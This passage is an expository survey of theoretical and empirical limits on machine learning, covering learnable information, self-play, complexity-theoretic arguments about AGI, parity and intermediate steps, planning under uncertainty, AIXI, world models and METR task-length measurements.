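Similarly, a short program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far too long. AlphaZero's millions of parameters make up for the computation it can't do during a game.

A network may also need skills that the program generating its data never used. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this with random sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol determines the probabilities for the next. They gave a network these probabilities for some of the symbols and hid the rest. The network learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, although the generating program did no estimation.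 Epiplexity was higher when only some of the probabilities were missing than when all or none were, because the network then needed both skills.

Working backwards can take a lot of computation. When the researchers hid up to five cells of a 32-cell starting row and ran rule 30 for four steps, the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

### The order of the data and transfer to new tasks

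Finzi and colleagues used a large collection of online chess games to test the effect of data order. They trained some networks on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but doing the reverse is hard. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict, but it also raised the epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets.

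They then trained networks with ten million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Networks trained in either order did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that they had learned more about chess, but the judging task also begins with a position, so they may just have had more practice at reading one.

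Differences between kinds of data are larger. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least, with more than 99% of the information in the images being random. The researchers also extended the simpler estimate to larger datasets with published scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a model and its training data. With unlimited computing power, their formula for the epiplexity of D tokens is

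β/(1 − β) × D0^β × D^(1−β) nats,

where β and D0 describe how the loss falls as training data increase. For a trillion tokens of text, their values of β = 0.285 and D0 = 1.49 × 10^9 give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is roughly 3% of the total information. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images, the formula gives about 5 billion bits. This may help explain why training on text has improved performance on such a wide range of other tasks, though text and images differ in many other ways too.

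They found another correlation in data from an earlier study of Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that chooses training data on which the loss is falling quickly. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on other tasks when trained this way, and its training data had a higher estimated epiplexity. But the higher estimate is not surprising, because choosing such data tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve.

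### Structure is not always useful

Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task, since a network can learn a lot of structure that the task doesn't need. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to show this. In the first, most of each sequence followed a rich, predictable pattern, and the relation that mattered for the later task appeared in only 10% of sequences. In the second, the pattern was simpler and the relation appeared in 95%. A general measure of learned structure favoured the first dataset in all three training runs, but networks trained on the second did better on the task in two of the three. However, Li's measure is essentially the final loss, which is closer to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity.

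Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, studied a fast approximation to epiplexity that image networks can be trained to maximise. They proved that two networks can have identical scores even when one's features allow perfect classification and the other's allow only guessing. In tests on ImageNet, training with the original objective gave 3.19% accuracy. Hiding parts of each image from the fixed network that does the scoring raised this to 7.02%. A third objective made the features much easier to predict, but accuracy was only 3.30%. All these accuracies are low, and the approximation scores a network's features rather than a dataset, so this is only indirect evidence about epiplexity.

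Epiplexity also doesn't measure how hard the structure is to find. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static quantity that leaves out the resources used in learning. It is defined by the best program that runs within the time limit, however long that program would take to discover. The practical estimates include the compute for one training run, but not for the other runs researchers needed to find good settings.

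### When self-play stops working

AlphaZero's success suggests that language models might also improve by setting themselves problems and solving them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems often stop improving or get worse after a few rounds. In one earlier system, the model tended to drift towards trivial problems, such as functions that just return their input.

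Liu and colleagues used the simpler estimate of epiplexity to study what models could learn from self-made coding problems. There were three types:

- Deduction: predict a program's output from its input.
- Abduction: find an input that produces a given output.
- Induction: write a program that fits given inputs and outputs.

Induction problems contained far more learnable information than the other two types, and stronger models wrote problems that contained more of it. The estimate of learnable information rose and then fell as the solving model became larger. The researchers think the largest models memorised answers instead of learning patterns, but they didn't test this separately. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing.

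In chess, an opponent of equal strength always provides a suitable challenge. A language model can check its answers to coding problems by running the code, but nothing ensures that its next problems will be the right difficulty to learn from. Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement. The parts of the system that set problems and check answers must improve along with the part that solves them. The model's size or thinking time must grow as the problems become richer. And the system must look for outside information that suits its current ability.

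These conditions are plausible, but the experiments were small and tested only existing self-play methods, so they don't show that meeting the conditions would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated. The need for outside information probably depends on the subject. In mathematics and much of programming, the answers follow from axioms and rules, so a closed system could in principle keep learning for a very long time. But to learn whether a new drug works, a system needs data from experiments.

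## Is finding the right program the harder problem?

A system with all the data it needs still has to turn them into a good program. For that, a good program has to exist (existence), the data have to distinguish it from bad ones (identification), and a training method has to find it in a feasible time (search).

Examples can be enough to identify a good program even when searching for one is hopeless. Suppose some program of a million bits labels photographs perfectly, and we have 70 million correctly labelled photographs, picked at random. By the same kind of counting that gives the generalisation bound for image classifiers, any program of up to a million bits that fits all these examples is almost certainly wrong on at most 1% of photographs. But there are more than 10^301,000 programs of that size, so nobody could find one that fits by trying them in turn.

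Much of the scepticism about language models concerns search or the amount of data. Guerzhoy sorted well-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they rely on, and found that surprisingly many depend on the claim that models can't learn the necessary program from a feasible amount of data. For example, Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world is hard to read as a claim that no suitable program exists, because large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions.

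### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that this search is infeasible for human-like AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

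They call her task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of up to n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit L, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so A only has to beat chance by a margin ε(n). This margin and her method's chance of success can both be small, as long as neither shrinks faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

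The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive random examples of n-bit inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some efficient program of up to L bits predicts every label, or no program of up to L bits does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

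1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours, and run the method on them.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find one that beats chance at some point. If no program of up to L bits beats chance, the method can't find one.
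5. So the test results answer Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Under a standard assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, no fast method can do that, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Step 4 works because the two cases are so far apart. In the second case, the best program's advantage over a coin toss is at most 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the advantage is less than 1 in 10^30, which is far too small to count as success.

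Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call any system that engineers produce in the near future a "decoy", which may look human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building the system in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole system.

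### The reply to the Ingenia theorem

Step 2 gives the method data that may be unrelated to human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the central flaw. The proof works only if the method has to succeed on every distribution of examples that some fast program can generate. If it only has to succeed on human behaviour, it may fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance cases, and there is no contradiction.

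The same proof would apply to much easier tasks. The mathematics doesn't change if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. Guerzhoy notes that the argument would even cover telling dark images from bright ones by their average intensity.

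In the satisfiability problem, we assign true or false to variables so that every condition on a list holds. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists if each condition mentions only two variables, so anyone who claims that a particular puzzle is hard has to examine that puzzle. Similarly, a proof about human behaviour would have to use some fact about human behaviour, but the Ingenia theorem uses only the fact that a fast process generates that behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that this doesn't even exclude "people" who mostly produce ungrammatical strings.

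The length limit is another weakness. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a program much longer than L might still predict the labels well. An engineer allowed to use a larger network than necessary could therefore beat chance in both cases, and we could no longer tell them apart by whether she succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues say that she can always buy more memory, but the theorem is about fitting the program within a given limit.

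Existing systems also meet the theorem's standard of success, which is only to do better than chance. Almost no random string of 100 characters is a reply a person would write, while a language model's reply of that length very often is. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that rigorous tests reveal differences between models and people. No doubt they do, but a model can differ from people and still do better than chance. The remaining defence is that performance will collapse for much larger n, but NP-hardness alone doesn't imply at what size that would happen, or that it would happen for this distribution at all.

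Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, and that some algorithms are impossible to learn from their results. For example, if a person encrypts each message with a new secret random key as long as the message, nobody can learn to predict the output. Guerzhoy replies that such cases are uninteresting unless an AI needs to predict them, and that people usually do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, or a program for the same calculation, the learning problem may become much easier.

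Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They don't answer the objection about arbitrary distributions there.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process can create human-level intelligence. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution didn't use recorded examples of human behaviour, and it ran for billions of years across an enormous number of organisms.

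### A learning problem that set theory can't settle

Undecidability does occur in learning theory. In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a learner exists.

The motivating example is a website owner who has seen only a sample of visitors and wants to show the advertisement whose target group visits most often. In the abstract version, visitors are points between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown probability distribution over some finite set of these points. From a sample, the learner has to name a finite set of points that contains at least 2/3 of the probability.

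They proved that this is equivalent to a kind of compression. Alice has a finite set of points and sends Bob only some of them. Bob has to answer with a finite set that includes all of Alice's points. This is easy with whole numbers. If Alice has 3, 8 and 20, she sends 20, and Bob answers with every whole number from 0 to 20. That doesn't work for points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many points lie below any point except 0.

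Whether a cleverer scheme exists depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the points on a line. The continuum hypothesis is that there are none. If it is true, Alice can always reduce three points to two, and learning is possible. If there are infinitely many sizes in between, learning is impossible. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis, and those axioms don't settle whether learning is possible here either.

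The construction is artificial. Chow (2019), in *Learnability*, points out that the continuum hypothesis can matter only for uncountable sets, while a computer's input and memory consist of finitely many bits. An arbitrary point between 0 and 1 has infinitely many digits, so no machine could read one in full. If we store each point in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 points, and the learner can name all of them.

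Ben-David and colleagues say that the problem may not be directly relevant to practical machine learning. They attribute its undecidability to a definition of "learner" that includes any mathematical function, whether or not a program can compute it. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hart (2019) suggests that the problem may not be so undecidable after all.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

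A second result is closer to practice. Neural networks are often unstable, meaning a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. In medical imaging, for example, a disturbance too small to see in a scanner's measurements can create false details in the picture. *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) reports that in some cases a stable and accurate network exists, but no algorithm can train it.

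Their theorem, which they first presented in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Antun, Colbrook and Hansen, 2021), is about how many digits of accuracy are possible. For any whole number above two, they construct a problem on which accuracy to that many digits is out of reach. If the number is three, the situation is this:

- No training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to three digits with a probability above one half.
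- An algorithm can reach two digits, but there is no limit on how many training examples it may need.
- An algorithm can reach one digit with only a few examples.

The difficulty comes from real numbers with endless digits. Antun and colleagues consider algorithms that can read the data to any finite number of digits, but never all of them. Suppose the correct answer is 0 if some quantity is exactly zero and 1 if it is even slightly larger. A program that has read a trillion zeros after the decimal point still can't determine which answer is right. Antun and colleagues built problems in which a tiny change in the data can similarly make the best network jump, although the problems look well-behaved by the usual measures.

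This result is less artificial than the one about the continuum hypothesis, because it concerns the kind of calculation that reconstructs images, but it again shows only that hard cases exist. Measurements from a real scanner are uncertain after a few digits, and a person with the same measurements couldn't work out the missing digits either. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), the same research also proves that under suitable conditions an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks for useful problems, such as reconstructing images from a limited number of measurements of the type that MRI scanners make.

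A related theorem suggests that one cause of instability is fixing a network's architecture before training, which engineers could avoid. According to *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), for many simple classification problems, any training procedure that fixes the architecture in advance produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. Accurate and stable networks for the same problems do exist, but their architectures differ from the fixed one.

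### Fitting small networks

The usual obstacle to search is time, even in tiny networks. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three neurons is NP-hard. Two of the neurons feed into the third, and each neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always tell whether some choice of weights fits all the labelled examples in a given list.

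Networks with billions of weights can be easier to fit than smaller ones. If a network's hidden layer has as many suitable neurons as there are examples, we can keep those neurons fixed and quickly find the output weights by solving a system of linear equations. Fitting the data with the fewest possible neurons is hard, but engineers rarely need to do that. A network that fits its examples this way may still predict new ones badly.

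*Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* gives an experimental example. The Boolean inner product of two lists of bits indicates whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. A deep network can compute it exactly with exponentially fewer neurons than a shallow one, but in simulations the smallest such deep network was very difficult to train. Adding a few neurons, mostly in the first hidden layer, made training much easier. So did designing the first layer to compare matching positions, which made the extra neurons unnecessary.

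NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and people solve many large NP-hard problems in practice, such as planning delivery routes. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes the present as an "Optiland", in which AI and other advances in computing provide most of the good consequences of P = NP while encryption remains secure. It is an open question whether training a model to learn the functions that intelligence needs is more like planning delivery routes or breaking encryption.

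### Parity

Parity is the clearest example of a simple function that is hard to learn by training. Somebody secretly chooses 50 positions in a 100-bit input. The label for each input is "odd" or "even", depending on how many of the bits in those positions are 1. A short program can compute the label, because the list of chosen positions takes only 100 bits.

The data also determine the function. There are 2^100 possible choices of bits, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 110 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below 0.1%. Each example is a linear equation, so we can easily find the right choice by elimination, much as students solve simultaneous equations in school. This takes about a million elementary steps.

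Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how small changes in the weights would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This works if a nearly right guess has a lower error than a completely wrong one, which isn't the case with parity. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 chosen bits is right exactly half the time, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 makes the guess wrong. A guess that includes none of the chosen bits is also right exactly half the time.

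We can calculate how faint the signal is.

1. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret choice is an average over inputs. For each weight, it is the average of the correct label (written as +1 or −1) times the network's sensitivity to that weight.
2. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For uncorrelated functions, the squares of these averages, added up over all 2^100 parities, can't exceed the mean square of the sensitivity.
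3. A typical parity therefore gets about 1/2^100 of that total, and its signal is about 1/2^50, or 1 part in 10^15, of the sensitivity's usual size.
4. Random variation between examples hides such a signal unless we average over roughly 2^100, or 10^30, examples.

Shorter parities are easier to learn. If the secret choice is 3 of 100 bits, there are only 161,700 possibilities. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that various ordinary networks learn short parities, with the error staying almost flat for a long time and then dropping suddenly. The number of training steps grows rapidly with the number of chosen bits, so the method soon becomes impractical for longer parities.

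The obstacle comes from combining ordinary networks with gradient descent, and a different method can remove it. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent on a specially constructed network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination, but somebody has to construct that network. If a small share of the labels is wrong, elimination fails too, and nobody knows a fast method. Some encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of this problem.

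### Writing out intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate results. If the label is the parity of 32 out of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose those 32. Suppose each example also lists the running parity after two of the chosen bits, after three, and so on up to 32. The first of these 31 results depends on only two input bits, and each later one depends on only the previous result and one new bit.

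To learn one step, a learner has to find the right pair among at most 94 items, which gives at most 4,371 possible pairs. All 31 steps together have fewer than 136,000 possible pairs, compared with 10^18 subsets. A wrong pair gives the wrong result on about half the examples, so a few dozen examples rule out nearly all the wrong pairs. Each step is also a parity of only two bits, which gradient descent can learn.

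Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, can learn long parities efficiently if it trains on such intermediate results. In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a simple transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that a single gradient update is enough if each step of the training data supplies the correct earlier results. They also proved that without intermediate results, gradient-based training with limited numerical precision needs very many updates.

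So whether a function is learnable depends partly on how the examples present it. This matters for language models because people write down many of their intermediate steps in proofs, textbooks, code and arguments. It also helps explain why chain-of-thought reasoning is useful, since a model that writes out its steps can use many easy functions in place of one hard one.

Reinforcement learning can find useful steps that no training text contains, but only if the model sometimes succeeds already. If one attempt in a thousand at a problem is correct, 10,000 attempts produce about ten successes to learn from, but if the rate is one in 10^18, they will almost certainly produce none. Parity is a bad case here too, because a model with completely wrong working still gives the right final answer half the time. A reward for the final answer therefore doesn't favour better working until the working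 is entirely right. Problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as a long number or a formal proof, give a more reliable signal, and rewards for correct intermediate steps help where someone can check those steps.

### What sets the pace in practice

If search is the main obstacle, better training methods should produce large gains without larger computers. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, achieving the same result in three years will take 1/216 as much computation as it does today.

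In a December 2026 post on measuring models, Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. If both figures are right, these much stronger models used less than about five times as much computation as GPT-4. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models with nearly equal pretraining loss supports the same conclusion, since reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in their scores.

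These figures support the view that good programs could have run on the available hardware before anyone knew how to find them. But "algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement not explained by increased computation, so it can include better data, better use of existing methods and errors in the estimates of computing power.

The case for hardware is also stronger than the figures suggest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. So a researcher who knew about transformers in 2012 would have gained much less from them on the computers of the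 time.

Researchers also need computers to find out which ideas work. A new training method may look good in a small test and fail in a large one, so a company has to run many experiments for each method it adopts. That may be why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible, because the final training run can need less computation while the search for better methods uses more and more.

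In a 2023 online exchange, *10 quick takes about AGI* predicted that the main bottleneck would be researchers' time to invent and test ideas, because by about 2019 computers and datasets had become large enough for many ideas to start working. One commenter replied that the limit would be hardware, "as it has always been", and another thought it extreme to play down both data and compute. The prediction about algorithms has held up well, but by that explanation, the ideas still had to wait for the hardware.

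The third candidate is data. Patel and Han argue that recent progress in pretraining comes mostly from better data, and the parity example shows how much this can matter. Adding the intermediate steps to each example makes an infeasible search easy, even though the function and the network stay the same. In mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly, companies can use more computation to produce such data, by having a model make many attempts and keeping the ones that pass.

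## Is choosing actions harder than describing the world?

A chess player who knows exactly how each move changes the board still has to work out which move to make. An agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, has to compare plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10^100 possible plans of 100 steps. An agent can also make mistakes that it can't undo, and because its actions affect what it observes, it may never see the evidence that would correct a false belief.

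### Planning with a known model

A planner can sometimes find the best actions without comparing every sequence of them. Suppose the world has 1,000 possible states and the planner always knows the current one. For each of 10 actions, it knows the probability of moving from any state to any other. This is a Markov decision process, and the planner can solve it by working backwards. It first finds the best action in every state when one step remains, then uses those results to find the best action when two steps remain, and so on. For 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications.

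*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that many problems of this kind can be solved in polynomial time if the problem lists every state explicitly. That is often impossible in practice. If 300 true-or-false facts describe a robot's surroundings, no computer could list all the possible states.

Planning is also harder when the planner can't see the whole state. In a standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening loses 45 points on average. Suppose the planner instead listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door three more times than behind the other, then opens the other door. It gains about 5 points on average, after subtracting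 the points lost on about four listens. So the best plan includes actions whose only purpose is to get information.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent has to choose actions without seeing the full state of the world. A plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. With two actions and two possible observations, a 10-step plan covers 1,023 situations, so there are 2^1,023 possible plans, or about 9 × 10^307.

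Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It is also at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers expect the worst cases to take exponential time.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no program can always tell whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof takes a program and constructs a world in which a successful plan has to spell out, action by action, the program's complete run up to the point where it halts. The world's hidden state is too small to store the run, but random events make a plan with an error in the run likely to fail. A planner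 that could tell whether a good plan exists could therefore solve the halting problem. Even approximating the best probability of success is undecidable, because correct plans are so much more likely to succeed than the others.

The approximation result depends on an unlimited future in which late rewards count as much as early ones. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most about 0.004% of the largest possible total. A planner can ignore those later rewards and choose among a finite number of plans, so the practical obstacle is again the amount of computation.

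### How planners save work

Planners rarely look for the best complete plan. Many plan a few steps ahead, take the first action, observe the result and plan again. AlphaZero does this in chess, examining promising continuations for a few moves and using a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. When the state is hidden, planners can keep a probability for each possible state, update these probabilities after every observation, and prepare only for the combinations of probabilities they are likely to meet.

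Another method is to simulate random futures. A thousand simulations estimate a plan's chance of success with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however many states the world has. But a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in any of them. A planner using this method can therefore do well on average and still overlook a rare, fatal risk.

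### What goes wrong with AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with Solomonoff induction, has unlimited computing power, so the amount of computation that planning requires doesn't limit it. But Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it can still act badly forever.

The problem comes from the choice of reference machine, the programming language that determines which programs are short. In prediction, a bad choice causes only a limited total error because incoming data correct it. But a bad choice can prevent an agent from ever receiving the data that would correct the error. The following proof scales rewards so that the largest possible total is 1.

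1. Choose any computable policy, such as "never do anything", and a small number ε.
2. Imagine a world that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows this policy. If AIXI ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward from then on.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this world 1/ε times as much weight as all of AIXI's ordinary expectations together.
4. While AIXI follows the policy, the punishing world and its ordinary expectations predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights.
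5. The expected reward for departing from the policy is therefore less than ε. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects at least ε from doing so.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI will do nothing forever as long as it expects that to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call the prior that causes this a "dogmatic prior". Similarly, someone convinced that lifts are deadly never takes one, and so never finds out that they are safe.

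Leike and Hutter also showed that if an agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is what AIXI would do under some reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in some environment without doing worse in another. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones, so AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't show that it acts well. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result about dogmatic priors to other classes of environments. These theorems rely on reference machines chosen to cause problems, and they don't show that an ordinary programming language would cause the same problems.

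More exploration can help an agent choose better actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that explores more when it expects to learn more. If Inq plans only a limited distance ahead, its behaviour approaches the best possible in every computable environment.

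But an agent with such a guarantee has to keep trying everything. If it stops trying an action, some computable environment fits all its observations and hides a large reward behind that action. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen and colleagues proved that every event the agent could cause eventually either happens or becomes impossible for it to cause. Since one such event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for no longer being able to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a situation in which near-maximal rewards are certain forever, because it could then safely stop exploring. The result holds without this assumption for all the agents of this kind known at the time.

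People avoid many fatal experiments by listening to others who know about the danger. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that similarly leaves exploration to a mentor. It is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, but that is enough for general intelligence if the mentor is a capable person.

### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

AIXI contains an explicit model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must learn how its world works, and can't just learn good reactions. They consider environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible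 chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot tries 100 times to pick up an egg, and it may choose between two goals: to succeed at most k times, or to succeed more than k times. If its grip works 30% of the time, a competent robot will choose the second goal when k is 20 and the first when k is 40. The value of k at which it switches shows that the probability is about 30%, even if the robot has never stated a probability. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

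|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Making the goals a hundred times longer reduces this to about 0.0075. The bound does not limit the error when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not contain a model. Such an agent can pick the best action without representing how likely that action is to work.

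They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments with a hidden state and to less general agents.

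Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. But their theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. For P = 0.001 and the same n and δ, the permitted error is almost five times P. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes fatal mistakes. And it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

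A narrower agent can work with a much less complete model of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model that predicts rewards, good moves and the value of a position, but doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like. It still reached superhuman strength in Go and chess. Christopher Grimm and colleagues call two models "value equivalent" if they lead to the same values for a chosen set of policies and goals. They showed in 2020 that enlarging this set leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains.

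These results are compatible with the theorem because it covers such a wide range of goals that almost every detail matters for at least one of them. An AGI would need to know more about the world than a chess program does, but still only the details that affect its tasks.

### Do errors accumulate?

A common argument against long plans is that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error makes the plan fail, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

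An agent that can correct its errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Programmers make many mistakes too, but they test their code and fix it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

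An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs, so the horizon reflects a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. GPT-5, a 2025 model, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

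METR runs each task six times. If every task of this length had a 50% chance of success in each run, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical results. For GPT-5, about two thirds did. Its failures therefore depended largely on which task it had, and less on random slips along the way, which doesn't fit the simple picture of accumulating errors.

### How long a task can agents complete?

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that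 models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal ratios of human time also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

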